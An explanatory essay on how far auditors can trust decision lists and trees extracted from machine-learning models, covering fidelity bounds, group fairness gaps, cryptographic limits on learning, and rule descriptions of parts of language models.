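In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) extracted short rule models from random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on 23 datasets. The forests averaged 0.851 on macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every class equal weight, and the lists from his method averaged 0.828. He did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. A single decision tree trained directly on the data also averaged 0.828, so a developer who plans to replace the forest may gain little accuracy by extracting rules from it.

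Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied five simulated drones that exchange messages while they search a grid for three targets. The neural networks captured all three in 48.2 per cent of runs. The decision trees distilled from them are easier to check, but model checking gave a figure of 43.8 per cent for them.

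### What fidelity guarantees

When the original model stays in use, the auditor has to know how much a fidelity figure allows her to conclude. Take a lending model $M$ and a list $L$ that describes it, with output 1 for "approve". Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the share of group A on which they disagree, and $\varepsilon_B$ the same for group B. Applicants on whom they agree count equally towards both approval rates, so only the others can pull the rates apart:

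$$\left|\Pr[M=1 \mid A] - \Pr[L=1 \mid A]\right| \le \varepsilon_A$$

The same holds for group B. The model's rate in each group is therefore within $\varepsilon_A$ or $\varepsilon_B$ of the list's, and the gap between the groups satisfies

$$\text{gap}_M \le \text{gap}_L + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$$

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves an exact version of the bound above. The list's gap minus the model's equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where a wrong approval cancels a wrong refusal. The bound is therefore reached only if all the errors in one group are approvals and all the errors in the other are refusals.

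A list can have high overall fidelity and still have a large $\varepsilon_B$. Suppose the list agrees with the model on 95 per cent of applicants and group B makes up a tenth of them. If all the disagreements fall in group B, they affect half of that group. The list might approve 60 per cent of each group while the model approves 60 per cent of group A and only 10 per cent of group B. The list would then show no gap in approval rates between the groups, although the model has a gap of 50 percentage points. Even with 99 per cent fidelity, the list and the model could disagree on a tenth of group B.

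Real differences are usually smaller than this worst case, but they can still matter. Balagopalan and colleagues trained sparse decision trees to imitate neural networks. On data about which law students pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 11.5 points below the average. On census income data, fidelity for the worse-served sex was only 1.1 points below. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and training the trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) found in *Fairwashing* that a rule list with high fidelity can look markedly fairer than the model it describes.

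The argument also works for forbidden actions. If the list never moves when a person is near, the network can move near a person only on inputs where it disagrees with the list. Suppose someone is near in 2 per cent of inputs. With an overall fidelity of 99 per cent, the network could still move in half of them. Disagreements in empty corridors do not affect this requirement, however many there are. An auditor therefore needs a separate fidelity figure for each group and each requirement, measured on the relevant inputs.

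### Fidelity over a whole run

Small disagreements are more serious when a policy makes many decisions in a row. If a network and a tree start from the same state, they go through the same states until they first disagree. With a disagreement rate of $\varepsilon$ per decision, the chance that they part within $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. Farooq and Iqbal use this to bound the probability of an accident under the network, $p_M$, by the probability under the tree, $p_L$:

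$$p_M \le p_L + H\varepsilon$$

The extracted trees matched the networks on 97.9 per cent of decisions, and a run lasts up to 200 steps. The model checker calculated a 0.3 per cent probability of collision for the tree. The bound for the network adds the 2.1 per cent disagreement rate for each of the 200 steps, which brings it to 420.3 per cent. Because this is above 100 per cent, it gives no information about the network's safety. Proving that the network's collisions stay below the required 1 per cent would take a tree that disagrees with it at most once in about 29,000 decisions.

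Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes:

| | Trees, by model checking | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Coordinated capture of a target | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The tree and the network have similar safety figures, which may be because few of their disagreements occurred at close quarters, where collisions happen. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares. A much larger share, 68 per cent, occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, which suggests that crowding makes cooperation harder to copy.

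This is good evidence that the networks are safe in the simulated task, but it comes from running the networks, so the auditor would have had it without the trees. The proof about the trees adds little, particularly because the model checker used estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

### Bounding disagreement by testing

To measure fidelity, an auditor runs the list and the model on the same inputs and compares their outputs. She doesn't need to know the correct outputs. The inputs must be independent of each other and of those used to extract the list. For a robot, they should come from runs in which the model is in control, because the list might steer the robot into states that the model never reaches.

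If an auditor finds no disagreements in 3,000 tests, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. If they find three disagreements, the limit rises to about 0.26 per cent.

A random sample of 3,000 applicants contains only about 300 from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so even if the list and the model never disagree on those 300, the upper limit on that group's disagreement rate is 1 per cent. The auditor should therefore sample each group separately. If about 3,700 tests in each of two groups show no disagreement, she can be 95 per cent confident that both groups' disagreement rates are at most 0.1 per cent. The gap between the groups under the model is then within 0.2 percentage points of the gap under the list.

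A faithful list can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. If she ran the model on 3,700 applicants per group and compared approval rates, the margin of error on the gap could be as large as 2.3 points. With the list, she can compute its approval rates from every application on record, without querying the model again, and add the 0.2 points.

The list saves the auditor no work when she checks for forbidden actions. If the list always stops near people, checking that the network agrees with it there is the same as checking that the network stops. A limit of 0.1 per cent is also weak for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, since it allows one wrong move for every 100 seconds spent near people. The list can still help the auditor find faults. If it breaks a requirement on some input, she can run the network on that input to see whether the network breaks it too.

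### When the inputs change

The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose that when the battery is low and a person is nearby, the network's output is "move" but the list's is "stop". In the tested wards the charger is in a storeroom, and none of the 3,000 tests includes this combination. If the hospital then moves the charger beside a waiting room and the combination makes up 5 per cent of inputs, the list will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, although neither the list nor the network has changed.

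If no input becomes more than twice as common as before, the disagreement rate can at most double. There is no such limit for inputs that never occurred before. Farooq and Iqbal similarly limit their results to drones that start at random positions. Drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary could behave differently.

*NeuroRule* (2026) reports experiments in which an evolutionary search produced rule sets from trained neural networks. The rule sets were slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar data but more accurate on data outside the range of the training values. Two models that differ in accuracy must disagree on a share of inputs at least as large as the difference in their accuracy. The result is encouraging for someone who wants to deploy the rules, but the rules would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs.

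### How faithful extracted rules are

Obregon's comparison is the most direct recent measurement for short lists. He applied four extraction methods to random forests and to boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For each dataset, he averaged 15 tests on data held back from training.

| Method | Rules, forests | Fidelity, forests | Rules, boosted trees | Fidelity, boosted trees |
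|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 20.0 | 91.6% | 14.5 | 91.0% |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 90.9% | 25.7 | 92.0% |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 88.2% | 13.7 | 86.5% |
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 76.2% | 3.3 | 72.9% |

Even the best of these extracted lists disagrees with its original model on about one case in twelve. If all those cases fell within a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the list would disagree with the model on more than 80 per cent of that group. Fidelity also varied between datasets, with a standard deviation of 8 to 9 points for the two best methods.

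The figures cover only the final output. RuleCOSI+ also attaches a probability to each rule, and it rated more than 70 per cent of its rules as certain. Obregon found that these probabilities were often too high, especially for rules that few cases reach. A bank that approves loans below a set risk of default would need a description with the right probabilities as well.

*ReasonX* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement for a much simpler surrogate. A tree of depth three, with at most eight leaves, matched a boosted-tree model on 92.1 per cent of held-out cases. Deeper trees can match it more closely, but their explanations are longer.

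How closely the trees matched the drone networks depended on the trees' size and input features. Trees of depth 10 matched the networks on 91.2 per cent of decisions. This rose to 97.9 per cent at depth 15, with about 1,800 tests per tree, and 98.3 per cent at depth 20, with about 4,200. A depth-15 tree written as a decision list would have about 1,800 rules. It also relied on features that Farooq and Iqbal designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees of the same depth that used the drones' raw observations matched the networks on only 78.2 per cent of decisions.

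Fidelity, the share of decisions on which an extracted model matches the original policy, does not reliably predict how well the extracted model performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a tree for the Atari game Road Runner had only 54.7 per cent fidelity but scored higher than the original policy. For Ms. Pac-Man, a weighted formula with 82.9 per cent fidelity played badly. A developer could reasonably deploy the Road Runner tree but should not use it to explain the policy it came from.

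An auditor should also ask what the extracted rules were compared with. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "fidelity" in the literature often refers to agreement with the training data rather than with the network. inTrees takes its candidate rules from the forest but sets their outputs using the outcomes in the data. If the forest is wrong about some group of patients, a rule may give the right diagnosis and so hide the forest's mistake.

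### The same outputs from different features

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested Rudin's point about features. They applied 12 methods to random forests on 67 real datasets and in 11 simulations, and ranked the methods both by agreement with the forest's predictions and by how closely their choice of features matched the forest's. On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank for predictions. (RCProb and RuleCOSI+ were not in the comparison.)

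Ranking the methods by how well they matched the forest's predictions often gave a different order from ranking them by how well they matched its features. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only two of 20 features. RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, matched the forest's predictions best but matched its features poorly. A single tree taken from the forest matched the forest's features best, including most of the irrelevant ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

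If a list and a model agree on every possible input, they depend on the same features, but if they agree only on the tested inputs, they may depend on different ones. When two features always change together in the data, the list can use either one without lowering its measured fidelity. To find out whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex, an auditor must query the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in sex, even if no such pairs exist in the records.

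### Exact copies

Rudin's claim that a description of a model must be wrong has exceptions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* converts networks into trees that give the same output for every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method, published by Vidal and Schiffer in 2020, that converts a forest or a set of boosted trees into the smallest possible single tree with the same outputs. Anything an auditor proves about the outputs of such a tree holds whether the developer deploys the tree or the original model.

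Rudin would reply that if the copy is exact, the original was interpretable all along. That follows only if the copy is short enough to read, and even the smallest identical tree may be very large, because it has to reproduce every decision, including those that don't affect any requirement. The auditor also has to trust the conversion or check it. Deciding whether a given tree matches a given collection of trees is NP-hard, so if a developer supplies a tree without showing how it was derived, the auditor may not be able to confirm in a reasonable time that the two are equivalent.

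## Which models have no short list

Even the smallest tree that copies a network exactly may be very large, so a better conversion method can't always help. Most functions of 20 yes/no features have no short list, because there are far more such functions than short lists.

Twenty features can take $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of values, and a function may give either output on each, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions. A one-literal rule pairs one of 40 literals with one of two outputs, which makes 80 possible rules. The number of lists with 100 such rules and a default is at most

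$$2 \times 80^{100} < 2^{634}$$

Almost no function therefore has a list of this kind, and allowing longer rules and longer lists hardly changes this. With 20 features there are $3^{20}$ possible conjunctions, because each feature can appear as is, appear negated or be absent. Even if a rule can use any of them, fewer than one function in $2^{2{,}000}$ has a list of 32,000 rules or fewer.

The same counting argument applies to every other compact form. A network with 5,000 32-bit weights can compute at most $2^{160{,}000}$ functions, so almost no function can be computed by a network of that size either. A policy that runs on a small network is already one of the rare exceptions. The count doesn't show whether such a policy also has a short list, so it is more informative to look at particular functions.

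### Parity and majority

Suppose a corridor light has 20 switches, and flipping any one of them toggles the light. The light is off when every switch is down, so it is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. This function is called parity.

The first rule of any exact list for the light must test all 20 switches. If it left one out, flipping that switch would change the light, but the rule would still apply and give the same output. So the first rule covers only one of about a million combinations. The obvious list has 524,288 rules, one for each combination with an odd number of switches up. The same argument applies to every leaf of a tree, so an exact tree needs all $2^{20}$ leaves.

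Allowing errors doesn't help if every combination is equally likely. A leaf reached without testing every switch is right for exactly half the combinations it covers, and a leaf reached after testing them all covers only one combination. A tree with 1,024 leaves is therefore right on at most 50.05 per cent of inputs.

A majority vote causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot has 21 sensors and stops when at least 11 of them read "blocked". The first rule in an exact list must test at least 11 sensors, because if it tests only ten, the other 11 can still decide the vote either way. An exact decision tree needs at least 705,432 leaves. There are 352,716 ways for exactly 11 sensors to read "blocked", and each needs its own leaf, because the leaf must test all 11 of those sensors. The same is true of the 352,716 ways for exactly 11 to read "clear".

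Majority is easier to approximate than parity. If all input combinations are equally likely, a list that copies the first sensor matches the majority vote on 59 per cent of them. Real sensors watching the same corridor would mostly agree, so a list that used two or three of them would rarely be wrong, and its errors would come mainly in close votes.

Neither function is hard to understand. Anyone can follow a vote by counting to 11, and one sentence explains the light. A machine with two states can compute parity by reading the switches in turn and changing state at each one that is up. Adriaensen and Maene extracted such a machine from some of their transformers. So a model can lack a short list and still have a short description of another kind.

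An auditor can also find that description. Suppose the light ignores some of its switches, and let $s_i$ be 1 if switch $i$ matters and 0 if it doesn't. With $x_i = 1$ for a switch that is up and $y = 1$ for a light that is on, each recording gives an equation

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{20}x_{20} = y$$

in which $1 + 1$ counts as 0. Servedio explains that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly finds values that fit all the recordings. About 1,850 independent recordings are enough for an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. An auditor who can operate the switches needs only 20 tests, one for each switch. But she has to suspect parity in the first place, and the recordings have to be right. If a random share of them are wrong, nobody knows an efficient method.

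One extra feature can make the list short again. With the feature "an odd number of switches are up", the light's policy is one rule and a default. With the number of switches up as a numerical feature, the policy has a list of 20 one-literal rules, starting with "if more than 19 are up, off" and "if more than 18 are up, on". The majority vote needs one rule if the features include the number of sensors that read "blocked". Whether a policy has a short list depends on which features its rules may use. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, for instance, matched their networks much better with features designed for the task than with raw observations. The auditor still has to check each added feature, which is easy for a program that counts switches but much harder for a network that detects people.

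### Functions that nobody can learn from examples

Some cryptographic functions are harder to describe than parity or majority. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses them to prove that, under standard assumptions about which codes are secure, some small circuits can't be learned from examples in polynomial time.

One of these codes is RSA. In a simple version, Alice chooses two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55. To send her the message 7, Bob cubes it, which gives 343, and sends the remainder after division by 55, which is 13. Alice raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 again, and gets back the remainder 7. She can work out the exponent 27 because she knows the primes:

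$$\frac{2(5-1)(11-1)+1}{3} = 27$$

With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the messages from the product alone.

An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each gives her an example of decryption, an input paired with its correct output, such as 13 with 7. An efficient algorithm that learned decryption from examples would therefore let her read Bob's messages. Yet decryption isn't complicated, since Alice can do it with a small circuit.

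Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest circuits to which this argument applies. Decryption involves repeatedly squaring the encrypted message, which needs no secret. In the example, the successive remainders are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Because $27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1$, Alice only has to multiply 31, 36, 4 and 13 and take the remainder. Kearns and Valiant made all the squares part of the input. Eve can compute them too, so learning is just as hard, but the remaining circuit has far fewer layers.

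Kearns and Valiant concluded that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn small Boolean formulas in general, or circuits with a fixed number of layers of weighted votes, which are a simplified kind of neural network. The same is true of finite-state machines in general, although the two-state machine for parity is easy to learn. These results hold whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, even if it only has to be slightly better than guessing.

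Rivest's algorithm learns $k$-DL in polynomial time for any fixed $k$. If every binary digit of the decrypted message had a decision list with at most three literals per rule, Eve could run the algorithm once per digit and break the code. So if RSA is secure, then for almost all long keys at least one digit has no such list. The same holds for any other fixed $k$. Since $k$-DL doesn't limit the number of rules, this excludes long lists of short rules as well as short lists.

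A few very long rules wouldn't help Eve's target either, because any list with $r$ rules can be rewritten with at most $r$ literals per rule. For example, "$a$ and $b$ and $c$: stop; otherwise: move" becomes "not $a$: move; not $b$: move; not $c$: move; otherwise: stop". If the original list has more rules, the conversion makes a copy of the rest of the list for each literal in the first rule and adds that literal's negation to every rule in the copy. Inputs that get past all the copies satisfy the whole first rule, so its output becomes the default. Each original rule adds at most one literal to any rule in the new list.

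These conclusions depend on unproven assumptions and concern families of circuits as the keys grow, so they don't show that a particular circuit with 20 inputs lacks a short list. Decryption also has a short description for anyone who knows the exponent, but Eve lacks a way to find it from examples.

Choosing the inputs may not help an auditor in Eve's position. Servedio describes pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these functions from random ones, even with membership queries. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold proved that circuits with five layers of majority votes can compute such functions if factoring certain large numbers is hard. A person can follow each vote by counting, but someone who sees only the circuit's final outputs can't learn to predict them.

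Ordinary training is itself an efficient way of learning from examples, so a network trained only on Eve's pairs won't learn to decrypt. But someone who knows the secret exponent could write the decryption circuit directly into a network's weights, so the cryptographic argument matters most when a developer may have hidden something on purpose. It doesn't show that policies trained in the usual way lack short lists.

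### Curved boundaries

Numerical features can cause difficulties unrelated to secrecy. Suppose the hospital robot must stop whenever a person is within one metre, and it observes the person's distance to the side and distance ahead. The positions that require a stop form a disk, but each threshold on one coordinate divides the floor along a straight line.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a tree must be to approximate a yes/no function if it may use only simple tests. Thresholds and straight lines count as simple because they can't separate a large set of points in every possible way. The researchers considered every probability distribution over the inputs and every permitted error, and proved that exactly one of these statements is true:

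1. For some distribution and some permitted error, no tree is accurate enough, however deep it is.
2. An accurate enough tree always exists, but no limit on its depth depends only on the permitted error.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every permitted error.

The main example is also a disk. The first case arises if the tests use only one coordinate, such as the distance to the side. The tree then gives the same output for a person straight ahead at half a metre and at two metres. If these are the only two positions and are equally likely, every tree is wrong half the time.

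If the tests can use any straight line across the floor, enough lines will approximate the circle as closely as a given distribution requires. But the second case arises when people stand closer and closer to the circle, some just inside and some just outside, because the tree then needs more and more lines.

An ordinary tree with thresholds on both coordinates has the same problem. If a million equally likely positions lie along a quarter of the circle, alternately just inside and just outside it, a tree with 1,000 leaves is right at most 50.05 per cent of the time. The thresholds divide the floor into boxes, one per leaf, and each box contains an unbroken run of these positions, so a single action is right for only about half of them.

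The third case arises if there is a gap around the disk in which people never stand. If nobody is ever between 1 and 1.1 metres away, a regular octagon fits into the gap. The policy then has a list of eight rules, one for each side of the octagon:

- beyond side 1: move
- beyond side 2: move
- and so on up to side 8
- otherwise: stop

The list is right for every position that can occur, whatever their distribution. Narrowing the gap to one centimetre raises the number of sides to 23. Each rule is short, but most of its tests use a weighted sum of the two coordinates, which is harder to read than a threshold on one coordinate. If the distance to the person were a feature, one rule would be enough.

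Bressan and colleagues show that if any limit based on the error exists, a constant limit exists too. The theorem is surprising because it rules out any case between the second and the third, such as functions that need one more level each time the permitted error halves.

They consider whether trees of some fixed depth $d$ can always beat guessing by a fixed margin, for instance by being right 51 per cent of the time under every distribution. If so, then for any finite set of inputs, a theorem from game theory gives a weighting of these trees such that, on each input, trees with at least 51 per cent of the weight are right. A fixed number of trees drawn according to the weights is enough for a correct majority on every input in the set. Replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree. If the set is a large enough sample from the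 distribution, the combined tree is also accurate on other inputs. Its depth depends on neither the distribution nor the permitted error.

Suppose that for every depth $d$ there is a distribution on which trees of depth $d$ hardly beat guessing. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions into one, giving each a smaller share than the last. They choose the mixture so that the required depth eventually exceeds any proposed limit.

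A constant depth can still be far too large for an auditor. For example, combining 101 trees of depth three gives a tree of depth 303. With 20 yes/no features, a depth of 20 is always enough, so the third case includes policies that need only one rule and even the corridor light. The theorem is therefore more useful for numerical readings than for a fixed set of yes/no features. Bressan and colleagues prove only that the trees exist and leave open how hard they are to find.

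### What happens with trained policies

None of these examples shows how often trained policies lack a short list. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to distil them. Ringer and Tokic converted ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves each. The table gives average rewards for six of them:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar) | −101 | −102 |
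| Swimming (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On most of the ten tasks, the tree did about as well as the network. On the landing task it did better, perhaps because the network had overfit to its training. But the tree earned 44 per cent less reward than the network on the running task and 54 per cent less on the walking task.

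Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy uses each node and removes the least-used nodes in batches. It runs the pruned policy and, if the reward falls too far, splits the batch in half to find which nodes the policy needs. Branches that lead to the same action then become a single leaf. For pole balancing, this last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss, which corresponds to a list of five rules and a default. The tree for the car had at most 340 leaves before pruning, even with a limit of 2,048.

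The poor results for running and walking are harder to interpret. Ringer and Tokic say the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably responsible. A tree with one fixed set of forces per leaf can produce at most 1,024 different sets, while a network can adjust its forces continuously. VIPER's much larger half-cheetah tree nearly matched its network, although that network earned less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. But the training method may also be responsible, since Ringer and Tokic fitted their trees only to states the network had visited, whereas VIPER also collects states the tree visits.

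Another of their experiments shows that a failed attempt can mislead. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned a reward of 237. Pruning it to 116 leaves lowered the reward to 138, but further pruning to 32 leaves raised it to 206. Someone who had stopped at 116 would probably have concluded that the task needs a larger tree. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 164 at 116 leaves and 91 at 32, so part of the difference may be chance.

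A failed distillation therefore doesn't prove that no short list exists. Rivest's algorithm can prove it for exact lists, because it fails only when no list with the permitted rules reproduces the recordings. For example, if each of three switches toggles a light and the recordings cover all eight combinations, the algorithm can't find even a first rule with at most two literals, because every such condition is true of at least one recording with the light on and one with it off. If the auditor can accept a few errors, she needs an exact search like CORELS to rule out short lists.

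A proof that one network has no short list does not rule out a short list for another policy on the same task. A different policy might earn the same reward with five rules, which would help a developer willing to replace the network.

### Rules for parts of language models

Researchers studying language models have begun by looking for rules that describe individual parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Its attention heads combine information about the current token (a word or part of a word) with information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a separate program for each head to split its output into features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They then looked for rules that predict when each feature is active.

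The simplest rules concern pairs of tokens. For example, one feature is active when the current token is "then" and "If" appeared earlier. When several such rules describe a feature, we can predict that it will be active if any one of them matches. The description is therefore a decision list in which every rule outputs "active" and the default is "inactive".

Other features need exceptions. One is normally active at the end of a web address, when the current token is "com" and "://" came before it, but the token "twitter" suppresses it. As a decision list, this is roughly:

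1. "twitter" earlier: inactive
2. "com" now and "://" earlier: active
3. otherwise: inactive

The list is a simplification, because the exception works by degrees. The head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, and "twitter" draws some of it away from "://". When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of such distracting tokens to other texts, the features' average activity fell further with each copy. They found possible exceptions of this kind for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for more in higher layers. A person who looks only at texts that activate a feature strongly will tend to miss these exceptions, because they occur in texts where the feature is weak or inactive.

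A third group of features depends on counting. One in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. Such features resemble the majority vote because they depend on how many tokens match, and a list without a count among its features would have to go through the combinations of matching tokens.

Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 token-pair rules describe most of the features well. The rules worked best in the early layers. In higher layers, more rules were needed and they were less accurate. The rules there also refer to features computed by earlier layers, which must be described too.

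The test was fairly easy. For each feature, it compared the texts that activated the feature most strongly with an equal number of random texts that didn't activate it at all. Few of the random texts would have closely resembled the active ones, so the test would seldom catch a rule that applies too widely. An auditor would want to test inactive texts that do closely resemble active ones. The test also measured only whether a feature was active, not how strongly.

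Even if the rules were perfect, a full description could need 29 million of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the researchers allowed 2,048 features for each, and this total assumes 100 rules per feature. The description would still leave out the model's other layers, which process one token position at a time, and wouldn't explain how the features together produce the next word.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied in more detail how four language models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the relevant parts of a model, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. They then kept the most important parts of Llama3-8B and set the rest to their average activity. This preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured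 by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring one. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

Many of these neurons follow recognisable patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Some others respond when one of the two numbers falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such simple pattern.

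The 96 per cent is the performance of a reduced version of the network that keeps its original weights, and the 91 per cent is the share of important neurons that fit a pattern, so neither measures the fidelity of a set of rules. A neuron counted as fitting a pattern if the prompts that activated it and those expected from the pattern overlapped by at least about 60 per cent. The prompts were limited to sums that the model had answered correctly, so the results are less useful for explaining why it makes mistakes.

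The patterns don't form a decision list, even though each resembles a rule. Many neurons respond to the same problem, each slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total score. No single neuron has to pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. To predict the answer from the patterns, an auditor would have to add up many small contributions.

Arithmetic has a short description that children learn at school: work column by column, carrying or borrowing where necessary. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the models use this method. As an account of a model, it would predict the right answer every time, including for the sums that the model gets wrong.
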